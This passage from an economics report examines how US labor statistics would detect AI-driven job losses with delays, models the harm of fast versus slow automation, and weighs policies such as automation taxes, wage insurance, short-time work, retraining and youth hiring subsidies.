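When firms adjust gradually, signs of the change should appear in roughly the order below. The delays listed come mainly from two reviews of US data, Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) and Beech's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026).

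| Indicator | Main US source | Age of the newest figures | What the source misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI use | Census Bureau survey of businesses | Under a month | How heavily firms use AI |
| 2. Time saved | Researchers' surveys of workers | A few months | Errors in people's own estimates |
| 3. Task changes | Occasional extra questions in the Census survey | Up to two years | Which workers' tasks changed |
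| 4. Vacancies | Online job ads | About a day | Whether the employer hires anyone |
| 5. Hires by age | State wage records | 4 to 9 months | Occupation |
| 6. Employment of entrants | Private payroll records | About two months | Firms outside the sample |
| 7. Unemployment in exposed jobs | Current Population Survey | A few weeks | People who never got such a job |
| 8. Benefit claims | State unemployment insurance records | About a week | New graduates and contractors |

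AI use is the earliest signal but also the weakest, since firms can use AI for years without changing how many people they employ. It is also hard to measure, with estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranging from 9% to 78%. The Census Bureau's figure rose from 10% to 17% in November 2025 because the Bureau had broadened its question.

AI companies' conversation logs show which tasks people use AI for, but the companies' users aren't a representative sample of workers. When Yin and Ogut (2026) reweighted the logs to match the national workforce, the estimated effects on employment shrank by 42% to 93%. This is a reason to be cautious about the Stanford finding that young people's employment fell most where users hand whole tasks to Claude.

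Surveys of time saved and task changes come closer to the decision that matters for jobs. In the Census Bureau's extra questions on AI, 44% of firms using AI said it helped workers with their tasks, 10% said it replaced tasks and 11% said it created new ones. Among firms that had automated tasks, 71% said it was only a small number. A clear fall in that 71% share would be a useful warning, but the Bureau has asked these questions only twice, about two years apart. O*NET, the Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves, can't replace them because its surveys cover an average of only 71 people per occupation and some of its data date from 2006.

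Data on job ads are available daily, but employers advertise some jobs they never intend to fill. One 2024 analysis put these "ghost jobs" at 18% to 22% of online listings. Ads also leave out jobs that people get through personal contacts or promotion, and the number of ads responds to interest rates as well as AI.

Hires are the most sensitive indicator. In the example, a 3% fall in the need for labor cuts first-year hiring from 8 people per 100 workers to 5, a drop of 38%. But the government's best data on hires by age are broken down by industry, not occupation. If a tenth of an industry's hires are normally for exposed jobs, a 38% drop in hiring for those jobs lowers the industry's total hiring by less than 4%.

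Unemployment and benefit claims are the last indicators to change. People who have given up looking for work don't count as unemployed, and someone who has never had a job usually can't claim benefits. Many who could claim don't. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that fewer than half of the unemployed file a claim in some years. Large employers must give notice of mass layoffs, but they send those notices to state and local governments, and no employer has to report a vacancy it leaves unfilled.

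Official figures are therefore quickest for AI use and benefit claims, at the two ends of the list, and slowest in the middle, where firms adjust through hiring. Beech concludes that no single source can reliably show when firms are cutting jobs through attrition. The order can also break down if a new competitor run mostly by AI takes an established firm's customers, because claims could then rise before anyone notices a change in hiring.

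### Why early changes are hard to see

A national survey of workers contains few people of a given age in a given occupation. If a survey reaches 50,000 workers, 7% of them are aged 22 to 25, and 3% of those work in software, it includes 105 young software workers. Random error in a count is roughly its square root, so the error here is about 10%. Comparing two such surveys raises the error to about 14%, and by the usual standard a change has to be about twice the error to rule out chance. Employment of young software workers could therefore fall by a quarter without the surveys showing it clearly.

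Detecting a 10% fall would take nearly 800 respondents in the group studied. Pooling a year of monthly surveys provides more respondents, but the average describes the middle of the year, so it is about six months old when the year ends. Goldschlag considers the Current Population Survey unsuitable for studying groups as narrow as programmers aged 22 to 25.

Employers file wage records for nearly all wage and salary workers, but most of these records lack job titles. The payroll company ADP has titles for many workers, so the best evidence on young workers comes from its data, even though its clients aren't typical of employers nationwide.

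Published figures can also change later. Fewer people and firms now answer the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys, which makes its first estimates less precise. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said a large downward revision to job growth, published after the 2024 election, had hurt the Bureau's credibility, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). President Trump fired the Bureau's commissioner in 2025, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data, and economists of differing politics warned that interference could undermine confidence in the Bureau. If people distrust the statistics, a correct warning may not persuade them to act.

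### Proposals for better data

Adding occupations to the wage records would probably be the most useful single reform, since it would fill the gap where firms adjust through hiring. Goldschlag suggests taking them from the job descriptions on income tax returns, or having employers report them to the states, as Washington state already requires. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) also favors adding occupations to state records, but warns that federal policymakers have little direct authority over those records and that firms may struggle to match their job titles to official codes.

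These records would still arrive months late, so Goldschlag proposes combining them with the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database built from reports that employers must file within 20 days of hiring someone. The combined data could show hires by occupation soon after they happen.

Another proposal would help identify the cause of a change in employment. The Census Bureau surveys firms about AI and holds records linking workers to employers, but it hasn't connected the two. Connecting them would let researchers compare hires and departures nationwide at firms that use AI and firms that don't.

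There is less agreement about the monthly survey of job openings and turnover. Nine senators, led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, asked the agencies to expand it. Goldschlag would add questions about AI, including how many hires and departures it caused. The Foundation for American Innovation would leave the survey mostly unchanged, because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses answer each month and a longer form could lead some of them to stop. It would put three short questions about AI use in the Current Population Survey, and more in a survey that will follow a new group of young Americans from 2027. The survey of young Americans would link AI use to people's later careers, but the results would take years.

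The research hub relies more on private data. "The government does not have the data," Sonderling told Axios. The Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share data and insights, including OpenAI, Google, LinkedIn, Indeed and Ramp. It doesn't list ADP or Anthropic, whose records the Stanford study used. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) had proposed agreements with payroll companies and AI developers, along with a panel of economists to publish regular forecasts.

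Private data can be quick and detailed, but a company can stop sharing them at any time, and AI companies have an interest in what the figures show. Both cautions apply to Anthropic's index, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), the company's economists designed to catch disruption before large effects emerge.

Governments have taken some smaller steps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) could give researchers a common way to group occupations. California tracks AI-related job losses, according to Moon's *California launches tracker for AI-related job losses* (2026). In Congress, AGORA's summary of the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) describes a bill that would collect data on AI adoption and require employers to disclose AI-related layoffs. It was still a proposal in August 2026. Three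 senators introduced another measurement bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4742* (2026), in June. Counting layoffs would give policymakers little extra warning, because the counts begin only when jobs are already being lost.

### The risk of a false alarm

A warning can also be wrong. If researchers test 100 occupations that AI hasn't affected, using a test that wrongly flags 5% of them, they will report about five declines that have nothing to do with AI. Requiring the same result in two separate years reduces the error rate to about 1 in 400, provided chance errors in the two years are unrelated. But waiting for the second year of data delays detection by 12 months, so in the earlier example help would arrive 18 months late instead of 6.

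More data would reduce chance errors but not mistakes about the cause. A warning set to trigger at the gap Meng and Chen found among young workers would also have triggered after the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions, before generative AI existed.

Brookings considers it premature to claim that AI has already harmed particular groups of workers. One reason is that measures of AI exposure don't match measures of AI use, and several clerical jobs rank high in exposure but low in use. Brookings also points to "streetlamp bias", the tendency to study whatever the available data cover. Researchers, journalists and consultants may be biased as well, because their own jobs are among those most exposed. The mix of occupations has changed at about the same pace since ChatGPT's release as it did after 1984 and 1996, when computers and the internet were spreading.

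A false alarm might lead a government to pay people to retrain out of occupations that still need them, and might lead students to avoid those occupations. In a Gallup poll, 42% of students working toward a bachelor's degree said AI had led them to give a fair amount of thought to their choice of major, and 13% said a great deal.

### Jobs in new firms appear late

Payroll statistics may also make job losses look worse than they are, because they record cuts at existing firms promptly but much new work late. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues this from evidence on the spread of computers. Both authors work for micro1, which recruits people to help train AI models, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. The company has an interest in the view that AI creates work, and the paper counts contract work of this kind among the jobs that payroll records miss.

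Between 1982 and 1998, new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost nearly a million a year. By 1998, 42% of payroll workers were at firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later. After five years, each year's new firms together still had about 80% of their original number of jobs, even after losses from closures.

These totals can't show that computers created the jobs, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs, so new firms look better at creating jobs than old ones in any period. Esposito and Zhang therefore also compared industries by how strongly automation patents from the 1980s applied to their occupations. The table shows the difference in employment associated with one standard deviation more exposure to these patents, in percentage points of the industry's 1978 employment.

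| | Firms operating before 1977 | Firms that started later |
|---|---|---|
| By 1982 | −5.0 (error 1.8) | +0.8 (error 1.3) |
| By 1998 | −9.4 (error 6.6) | +5.9 (error 7.2) |

The early loss at older firms is clear, but the later gain at new firms is smaller than its margin of error, so it is only suggestive evidence for the part of the argument that matters most here.

The paper's simulation makes AI 50% more efficient in its use of computing power and cuts the effort of starting a new project by 25%. Total paid hours fall at first because existing firms can save labor at once, while increasing sales and developing new products take time. If the efficiency gain arrives suddenly, hours drop by 4.6% and recover after about three years. If it spreads over about seven years, hours fall by only 0.23% at the lowest point and recover in just under seven years. If people respond to higher incomes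 by choosing considerably more leisure, hours are still about 0.5% lower 15 years after a sudden gain.

Esposito and Zhang then assumed that work in new activities takes an average of one to three years to appear in the statistics, because founders and contractors often do it before anyone joins a payroll. In the gradual case, recorded hours fall by 0.6% to 1.0% when actual hours fall by 0.23%, and the recovery appears in the statistics up to about five years late. A government relying on those figures would think AI had destroyed several times as much work as it had.

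Evidence from the AI era is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it. In studies Esposito and Zhang cite, the number of new businesses grew 10% to 20% more in industries where AI is most useful to founders. Businesses with no employees increased by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. But most of these businesses are part-time, and no evidence links the increase to AI. In payroll data for 72 industries through early 2026, neither job losses at existing workplaces nor jobs at new ones had a clear link to AI exposure. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that this result would appear if adoption were slow or if AI had no effect at all.

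Even if total hours recover, the people who gain work may not be those who lost it. A new software company in one state does not help an insurance clerk laid off in another. Counts of new business applications would therefore help check claims about total employment, but they would be a poor reason to delay help for a particular occupation.

### How forecasts change the window

The time until layoffs depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly firms adopt it. In the example, the fall in the need for labor doubled each year. The table changes only how fast the yearly fall grows, and keeps the 3% fall in the first year, the 8% attrition and the 30 months for detection and delivery.

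| The yearly fall in the need for labor | Layoffs begin after | When help arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by a third each year | 48 months | 18 months early |
| Doubles each year | 24 months | 6 months late |
| Triples each year | 12 months | 18 months late |

All three cases look the same in the first year, so a government can't use data from that year to determine which one it faces. A faster change should be easier to detect once it starts, which would shorten the 12 months of detection. But in the fastest case, help would be 6 months late even if researchers detected the change immediately.

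Forecasts are therefore the only guide in the first year, and they differ widely. Tawil sorts them partly by whether they expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably within 5 to 10 years or only later. AI has improved quickly in 2026, so the case for a long window now depends more on slow adoption. Esposito and Zhang report that 45% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026, a share that personal computers took sixteen years to reach. But only 24% of US employers reported using it in October.

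The disagreement exists even within Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), its economist Peter McCrory and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agree that beginners in highly exposed jobs are the most vulnerable, but disagree about whether this is an early sign of a catastrophe or a normal adjustment. McCrory accepts that much larger effects are possible if AI begins to automate innovation, but doesn't expect them as soon as Amodei does.

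Even an uncertain forecast can give policymakers more time. If officials draft a law and set up its administration while researchers are still gathering evidence, they can complete 9 of the 18 months of delivery work before detection. In the original example, help would then arrive 3 months early instead of 6 months late. If the forecast proved wrong, the government would lose only what it spent on preparation, which is much less than the cost of an unneeded program.

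## How the speed of adoption changes the cost to workers

A fast transition leaves governments less time to prepare and does more harm for the same number of jobs lost. Suppose 1,000 people in a city lose their jobs to AI. If the losses are spread over ten years, about two people start looking for work each week, which local employers and colleges can probably handle. If they all happen within a year, about 20 people start looking each week. They compete for the same vacancies and course places, so each waits longer and some stop looking.

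### The queue for new work

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, holds the eventual amount of automation fixed and changes only how quickly it arrives. In his model, AI ends up doing 35% of the work that people used to do, and firms have already made a tenth of that change, so another 31.5 of every 100 workers lose their jobs however fast the rest happens.

Adoption follows an S-curve, slow at the start and end and fastest in the middle. If *p* is the share of the change that firms have completed and *k* sets the speed, the share of the workforce that loses its jobs each year is:

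job losses per year = 35% × *k* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Job losses peak when firms are halfway through adoption. The peak is 2.6% of the workforce a year on the slower of the two main paths, where the adoption speed *k* is 0.3, and 8.8% on the faster path, where *k* is 1.

Displaced workers then have to retrain and find new work. Without crowding, this takes about nine and a half months on average, a figure based on US federal training records. But the system can place only a limited number of people a year, and Levy Yeyati's main scenario sets that ceiling at 2.6% of the workforce, the same as peak job losses on the slower path. With *U* people waiting and a ceiling of *Z*, the number placed each year is:

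placements per year = *Z* × (1 − e^(−1.26 *U*/*Z*))

When few people are waiting to be placed, almost all of them move through at the normal speed. As the queue grows, placements approach their limit, *Z*, and each new arrival lengthens the wait for the rest. The average wait is about one year when the queue is 1% of the workforce, about two years at 5%, and nearly four at 10%.

People in the queue sometimes get a chance to leave the labor force, for example by claiming disability insurance or retiring early. They take it if it is worth more to them than waiting. Faster adoption makes waiting less attractive because the queue is longer and because those who get through enter their new occupations at around the same time, which temporarily lowers pay there.

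| | Slower path | Faster path |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Further job losses, per 100 workers | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good | 8% | 26% |
| Workers who leave for good, per 100 workers | 2.5 | 8.2 |

The model produces the 26% figure, but Levy Yeyati chose its settings so that the slower path would give 8%, to match a January 2024 US survey of displaced workers. In that survey, 4% of people aged 20 to 34 had left the labor force, compared with 18% of those aged 55 to 67, so an older workforce would probably lose more people.

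### When a faster transition pays off

The faster path also brings higher productivity sooner. Levy Yeyati weighs this benefit against the time people spend in the queue and the future earnings lost by those who leave. Time outside work has some value, so his measure of welfare counts only 42% of the leavers' lost earnings as a loss. By this measure, the faster path breaks even if completing adoption raises labor productivity by a further 7.2%. If only output counts, the break-even gain is 12.0%.

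He compares these thresholds with three estimates of AI's effect on productivity: 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest estimate justifies the faster path in terms of welfare, and none does in terms of output.

But those estimates may be too low for an economy where AI does 35% of the work. The jobs still to be displaced account for about 19% of the economy, since they make up 31.5% of labor and labor receives 60% of income in the model. By Hulten's theorem, a 7.2% gain requires AI to do this work about 38% more cheaply than people, and a 12.0% gain requires about 63%. AI that costs a small fraction of a wage would meet both requirements. A fast transition is most harmful when AI is good enough to replace people but not much cheaper, like the "so-so" technologies described by Acemoglu and Restrepo. Even when the total is positive, the calculation gives a dollar gained by a shareholder the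 same weight as a dollar lost by a displaced worker.

The next table shows how the welfare threshold moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Productivity gain needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | 7.2% |
| AI eventually does 25% of the work | 3.8% |
| AI eventually does 45% of the work | 9.9% |
| Time outside work is worth 30% of earnings, not 58% | 9.5% |
| Time outside work is worth 72% of earnings | 6.1% |
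| The system can place twice as many people | 3.4% |
| The system can place half as many people | 9.0% |

The threshold depends most on the amount of automation, the value of time outside work and the capacity of the system. Other changes, such as a different formula for the queue, leave it close to 7.2%. Capacity is the least certain of the three, because Levy Yeyati had no measurement of it and tried a range of values. The effect of scarce capacity also has a limit. If the system can place only a sixth as many people, the threshold drops back to 7.6%, because so many workers already give up when adoption is slow that faster adoption causes fewer additional workers to do so.

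Two other assumptions probably make the model too pessimistic. The first is that everyone whose work AI takes over loses their job. Real firms could absorb job losses of 2.6% a year by not replacing people who leave, though job seekers would then find fewer openings. The second is that AI does not raise productivity in the occupations displaced workers move into. If it did, pay there would hold up better and more people would keep looking for work.

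### Why a tax on automation might be temporary

When a firm dismisses a worker, other job seekers wait longer for work, but the firm doesn't pay for their lost earnings. At the peak of the slower adoption path, one more displaced worker costs the others waiting a total of 1.29 years of average earnings, on top of the 1.22 years the worker loses. Five years later, the cost to others is only 0.46 years, partly because the calculation discounts later losses. A firm choosing between those two dates has no reason to consider this difference and may automate at the worst time. A tax that is high at the peak and falls as the queue for jobs clears would give the firm a reason to consider it.

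Economists had argued for slowing automation before generative AI. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) studies displaced workers who take a long time to move to new jobs and can't borrow much in the meantime. Suppose automation costs a worker $10,000 now and brings them $13,000 in ten years, through cheaper goods and a better job. At 2% interest, $10,000 today is worth about $12,200 in ten years, so a worker who could borrow would come out ahead. A worker who can't borrow has to spend less on rent or food now and might need far more than $13,000 to make up for it. Firms take account of the interest rate but not this hardship, so they automate too quickly.

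In Beraja and Zorzi's model, slowing automation with a tax raises welfare by 4%, and the gains remain important even with generous social insurance. Slowing automation improves efficiency, so the government would do it even if it had no wish to redistribute income. The tax could end after about 40 years, when the displaced workers have found other jobs or retired. After that, it would only hold back useful technology.

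In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) find that changes in trade or technology do less harm in the short run when they are gradual, because workers have time to move. A temporary tax can make a sudden change gradual, and is worthwhile even if it makes workers try less hard to find other work. Lehr and Restrepo applied their formulas to import competition from China, to the automation of routine jobs and to Colombia's opening to trade in 1990, which they conclude should have been more gradual. Their argument supports managing how fast a technology spreads, but in most cases it doesn't support slowing its invention, especially if the government can set such taxes well.

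In a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, cited in *The AI Layoff Trap*, the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced generations retire. New workers choose their occupations knowing what robots can do, so they don't need the tax to protect them.

That reasoning fits AI less well, because AI improves too quickly for students to know which occupations will be safe. If new workers can't make an informed choice, the case for ending the tax when older workers retire is weaker. Ending it abruptly could also lead firms to put off automating until the tax expired and then dismiss people at the same time. A tax that declines on a published schedule would avoid this.

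### When dismissed workers stop spending

*The AI Layoff Trap* gives a different reason for a tax, which is that firms ignore the spending lost when they dismiss workers. In the earlier ten-firm example, replacing a worker saves a firm 30 but lowers every firm's profit by 5, so the ten together lose 50. The table shows what a firm gains by replacing its worker under different policies, whatever the other nine do.

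| Policy | Gain to the firm | Does it replace the worker? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 − 5 = 25 | Yes |
| Universal basic income | 25 | Yes |
| 40% tax on profits | 15 | Yes |
| Voluntary agreement among the ten firms | 25 from breaking it | Yes |
| Support that restores half the lost spending | 30 − 2.5 = 27.5 | Yes |
| Tax of 45 on each replaced worker | 30 − 5 − 45 = −20 | No |

A basic income raises every firm's sales whether or not the firm automates, so it doesn't affect the decision to automate. A tax on profits makes the gain from automating smaller but never turns it into a loss. Support for displaced workers, such as retraining or payments that top up a lower wage, doesn't stop firms replacing people, but it reduces the damage. In the example, with that support, the ten firms together would lose only 25 per replaced worker, less than the 30 saved. In the full model, where each further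 task is harder to automate than the last, firms still automate somewhat too much until displaced workers recover all their income. Giving workers shares in their firms also helps, because they spend part of the profits, but it doesn't solve the problem.

The tax of 45 works because it equals the profit the other nine firms lose when one firm automates. If AI saved 60 per worker, the firm would still automate, because it would gain 10 after tax, and automating would also be best for the ten firms together. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, so that displaced workers recover more of their income and the tax can fall over time.

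The trap gets worse as the number of competitors grows, because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss. A monopoly would avoid it altogether. The model therefore predicts that excessive automation will be greatest in industries with many small firms. If firms were caught in the trap, profits would fall during mass layoffs, but layoffs haven't yet happened on the scale needed to test this.

### Whether total spending would really fall

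Many economists doubt this loss of spending would happen. Several of their arguments are replies to a February 2026 essay by Citrini Research, which described layoffs and falling demand reinforcing each other. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), Tyler Cowen replies that producing more goods generates the income to buy them, and that prices would fall until people could afford them. Brian Albrecht points out in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that income going to capital doesn't disappear, since technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers.

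*The AI Layoff Trap* accounts for owners' spending and finds that it narrows the gap but doesn't close it. However, the model covers only one industry. When a dollar of spending moves from restaurants to data center construction, it stays in the economy, and construction firms hire people too. The harm to the whole economy depends on whether owners save much more than workers do and whether anyone borrows and spends those savings.

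In Fornaro and Wolf's model (*Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, 2026), workers spend everything they earn, and the richest tenth of households save a large part of their income. In their example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and the economy's capacity to produce by 10%, and the outcome depends on the central bank.

| | Output in the long run | Workers' income in the long run |
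|---|---|---|
| The central bank leaves the interest rate, after inflation, unchanged | 7% lower | 12% lower |
| The central bank keeps everyone employed | 10% higher | 4.5% higher |

A central bank could therefore prevent the slump, but not easily. Early in the transition, full employment requires wages to fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut pay, so prices have to rise, and the bank has to accept higher inflation. Later, workers' weaker spending could push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, where the bank has little room to act. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labor to help with both problems. They describe their assumptions as pessimistic and don't predict a slump.

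In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) finds that automation can raise or lower long-run consumption, depending on how productive it is, who owns the gains and whether workers can move to better jobs. A rough comparison with US data puts today's economy near the boundary between those outcomes.

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) accept that layoffs can reduce demand but dispute the remedy. In their model of a city's service firms, a team of specialists working with AI earns more on each sale, while a firm that relies mostly on AI has a smaller payroll. Teams are therefore more profitable when sales are high. For example, if a firm keeps 90% of each sale with a full team and 60% if it automates, and its payroll is 60 with the team and 30 without, the team is more profitable when sales exceed 100.

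| | Profit with a team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|
| All firms keep their teams, and each sells 120 | 48 | 42 |
| All firms automate, and each sells 80 | 12 | 18 |

No firm wants to automate while all the others keep their teams. Once all have automated, no firm wants to rebuild its team alone, although all would earn more if they rebuilt together. In this case, the government can use a temporary tax on automated firms, pay the money to firms that keep their teams, and stop once the teams are back. California already does something similar by making carmakers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more.

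This result depends on people and AI together doing noticeably better work than AI alone, which may stop being true as AI improves. It also depends on payments for AI leaving the local economy. They do in most cities and many countries, but in the United States much of the money goes to American companies, which spend part of it at home.

The queue is a better reason than lost spending to worry about a fast transition. Central banks can do a lot to support total spending, but much less to help an insurance clerk qualify as a nurse.

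### The case against slowing adoption

Slower adoption means going without some output for years. In Levy Yeyati's model, if full adoption raises output by 10%, taking the slower path instead of the faster one costs the equivalent of a little under half a year's national output, at his discount rate of 4%. Everyone who would have benefited from cheaper goods and services shares that cost, including people whose jobs were never at risk.

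Current workers may also gain more than they lose. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) estimates how AI would change wages as people switch occupations and learn new skills. In its scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and current workers gain the equivalent of a 15% to 45% rise in lifetime wages after the costs of adjusting. The least skilled gain most, because AI makes more jobs simple enough for them to do. However, if the model includes the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for low-skilled workers, the average wage gain shrinks to 0.3%. A tax that made AI more expensive to use could have a similar effect.

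The model assumes that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. It therefore has no queue of workers waiting for jobs and can't show the harm that Levy Yeyati describes. Both studies can be right if most workers gain and a minority leave work for good.

Adoption may also slow down without a tax. Fortune (2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities, in a response to Citrini, argues that replacing large numbers of office workers would take far more computing power than is used now. The extra demand would raise the price of computing, and firms would keep people for any task where computing cost more than wages. This limit depends on how quickly companies build data centers and make models more efficient, so it may not last long.

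Competition from abroad limits what one country can do. If only one country taxes automation, firms could move the work elsewhere, and that country's workers would lose their jobs anyway. The risk is greatest for services that customers can easily buy from abroad, such as software, and small for nursing or building repairs. *The AI Layoff Trap* suggests international coordination or a border charge like those some governments use for carbon emissions. A border charge would be hard to apply to software, because customs officers can't see how many people a foreign supplier employed to write it.

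The most practical objection is that a tax office can't easily tell automation from assistance. Two firms can buy the same AI subscription, and one may use it to help its lawyers while the other uses it to do without them. *The AI Layoff Trap* proposes using payroll records, purchasing records and audits, and argues that even an imprecise tax would do some good. But each obvious thing to tax has a serious flaw:

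| What the government taxes | Problem |
|---|---|
| Spending on AI | Hits firms that use AI to help their staff |
| Layoffs | Misses firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave |
| Any fall in headcount | Hits firms that are losing customers |
| Output per worker | Hits firms that become more productive in any way |

None of the first three would apply to a new firm that never had many employees, unless it spent heavily on AI. A tax on layoffs could also discourage hiring, which would hurt beginners most.

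Helping displaced workers move into new jobs faster would lower the cost of a fast transition without requiring anyone to define automation. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling the number of people the system can place in jobs each year cuts the cost that one more displaced worker imposes on others in the queue from 1.29 to 0.31 years of earnings.

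## Which policies fit a delayed effect

Most American programs for workers deal with layoffs. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job, and federal law requires large employers to give notice before mass dismissals. If firms cut hiring first, the people affected are mostly young, and they get neither benefits nor notice because nobody has dismissed them.

### What the safety net responds to

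To qualify for unemployment insurance, people need enough past earnings, usually from the first four of the last five completed quarters. A graduate who can't find a job after college often hasn't earned enough. SIEPR reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026.

When many people are out of work, states pay extended benefits, typically for 13 more weeks. Under the standard federal rule, the insured unemployment rate, the share of covered workers drawing regular benefits, has to reach 5% and be at least 20% above its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. People who have never had a job don't draw benefits, so they don't raise this rate.

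The comparison with previous years also prevents extended benefits from starting when a state's rate rises slowly. Suppose the rate rises by 10% a year, from 4.6% to 5.1% and then 5.6%. The latest figure is only 15% above the average of the previous two, so benefits don't start. The rate would have to rise by about 13% a year to start them, so at 10% a year they never start, however high the rate gets. States can adopt other triggers, such as a flat threshold of 6%, but not all have done so.

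The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, defined as one that affects at least 500 people at a site, or at least 50 who make up a third or more of its staff. Closing a site with 50 or more workers also requires notice. An employer could dismiss 300 people from an office of 1,000 without notice, and a firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave doesn't have to give any.

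### Wage insurance

Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job. The United States ran such a program for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It covered workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000. They received half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $44,000 would have received $8,000 in the first year and the remaining $2,000 in the second.

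Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers who had just turned 50 when they lost their jobs with workers slightly too young to qualify for the program. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so the difference in their outcomes measures the program's effect. According to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026), the program raised the probability of employment by 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. Most of the gain in earnings came from workers finding jobs sooner.

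Wage insurance is a good fit for the period after layoffs begin, when displaced workers are looking for new jobs. It pays only displaced workers who have found new work, so it costs little if few people lose their jobs. But the evidence comes from older workers, many of them from factories, and the old earnings limit in the U.S. program would exclude an analyst whose pay fell from $90,000 to $65,000. The program no longer takes new groups of workers because its authorization lapsed in 2022.

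Job-search help works best when there are enough jobs. If jobs are scarce, helping one person find work sooner can make another wait longer. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested this in 235 French areas by varying the share of young, educated job seekers who got intensive help, from none to all. After eight months, those with help were more likely to have a stable job. That gain soon faded, and part of it came at the expense of other job seekers in the same area, especially where the job market was weak.

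### Short-time work

Under a short-time work program, a firm that needs 15% less labor can cut everyone's hours by 15% instead of dismissing staff, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. According to AI Frontiers, such a program, *Kurzarbeit*, helped make Germany the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. Some economists give more credit to years of wage restraint and to agreements that let firms bank overtime.

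Short-time work programs, which subsidize reduced hours so that firms can avoid layoffs, suit recessions better than automation, because a firm needs its workers back when a recession ends but not for tasks that AI has taken over. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais (2023) found that Italy's program saved many jobs in the short run. When a firm's troubles were lasting, however, the program kept workers in unproductive firms instead of letting them move to better ones.

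Short-time work could still let firms shrink through attrition instead of layoffs. At 20% annual attrition, the firm with 100 workers needs about 10 months to shrink by 15% without dismissing anyone, so a 10-month subsidy would be enough. At 8% attrition it needs two years, the longest Germany has usually allowed, even in a crisis. The firm has no reason to hire during that time, so the program doesn't help beginners.

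### Retraining

The United States spends little on training compared with other rich countries and gets a poor return, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute (2025) also finds that workforce programs are underfunded, backward-looking and badly matched to local needs. A national randomized evaluation of federal training for adults and dislocated workers found no gain in earnings over 30 months.

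Results for workers displaced by trade were better. Hyman (2018) found that those who got assistance, including training, earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers whose applications were denied, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. But the program missed many of the workers it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth (2026), which concludes that help for people displaced by AI has to be fast and large enough to match the disruption.

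The most relevant evidence comes from Hyman, Lahey, Ni and Pilossoph (2025), who studied 1.6 million spells of federally funded job training between 2012 and 2023. They matched trainees with similar people who received only job-search help.

- Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, by about 25% less than it raised the earnings of less exposed workers.
- Exposed workers who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.
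- Gains in every group came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers.

Because AI's effect on employment may be delayed, what matters most about a policy is when it helps. Retraining seems to work while employers are still hiring, so money spent on it before layoffs begin should go further than money spent during a slump. *A Future That Works*, from the workforce nonprofit JFF, takes a similar approach. It proposes a tax credit for training workers who earn $82,000 or less and a higher limit on how much federal money local boards can spend on people who still have jobs. But nobody knows which occupations will be safe, so people who retrain early have to choose with less information than those who wait.

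### Getting beginners hired

A hiring subsidy lowers the cost of employing a young person. Sweden tried this on a large scale between 2007 and 2009, when it cut employers' payroll tax for workers aged 26 or under from about 31% to about 16% of wages. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim (2019) compared these workers with slightly older ones. Youth employment rose by two to three percentage points, and workers' take-home pay did not change, so employers kept the saving and used some of it to hire.

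In later work they found that the effect on employment doubled over the following years and was still there three years after Sweden began to repeal the cut in 2015. This is the best argument for using a subsidy against a temporary fall in hiring, because people who find work through the subsidy keep working after it ends.

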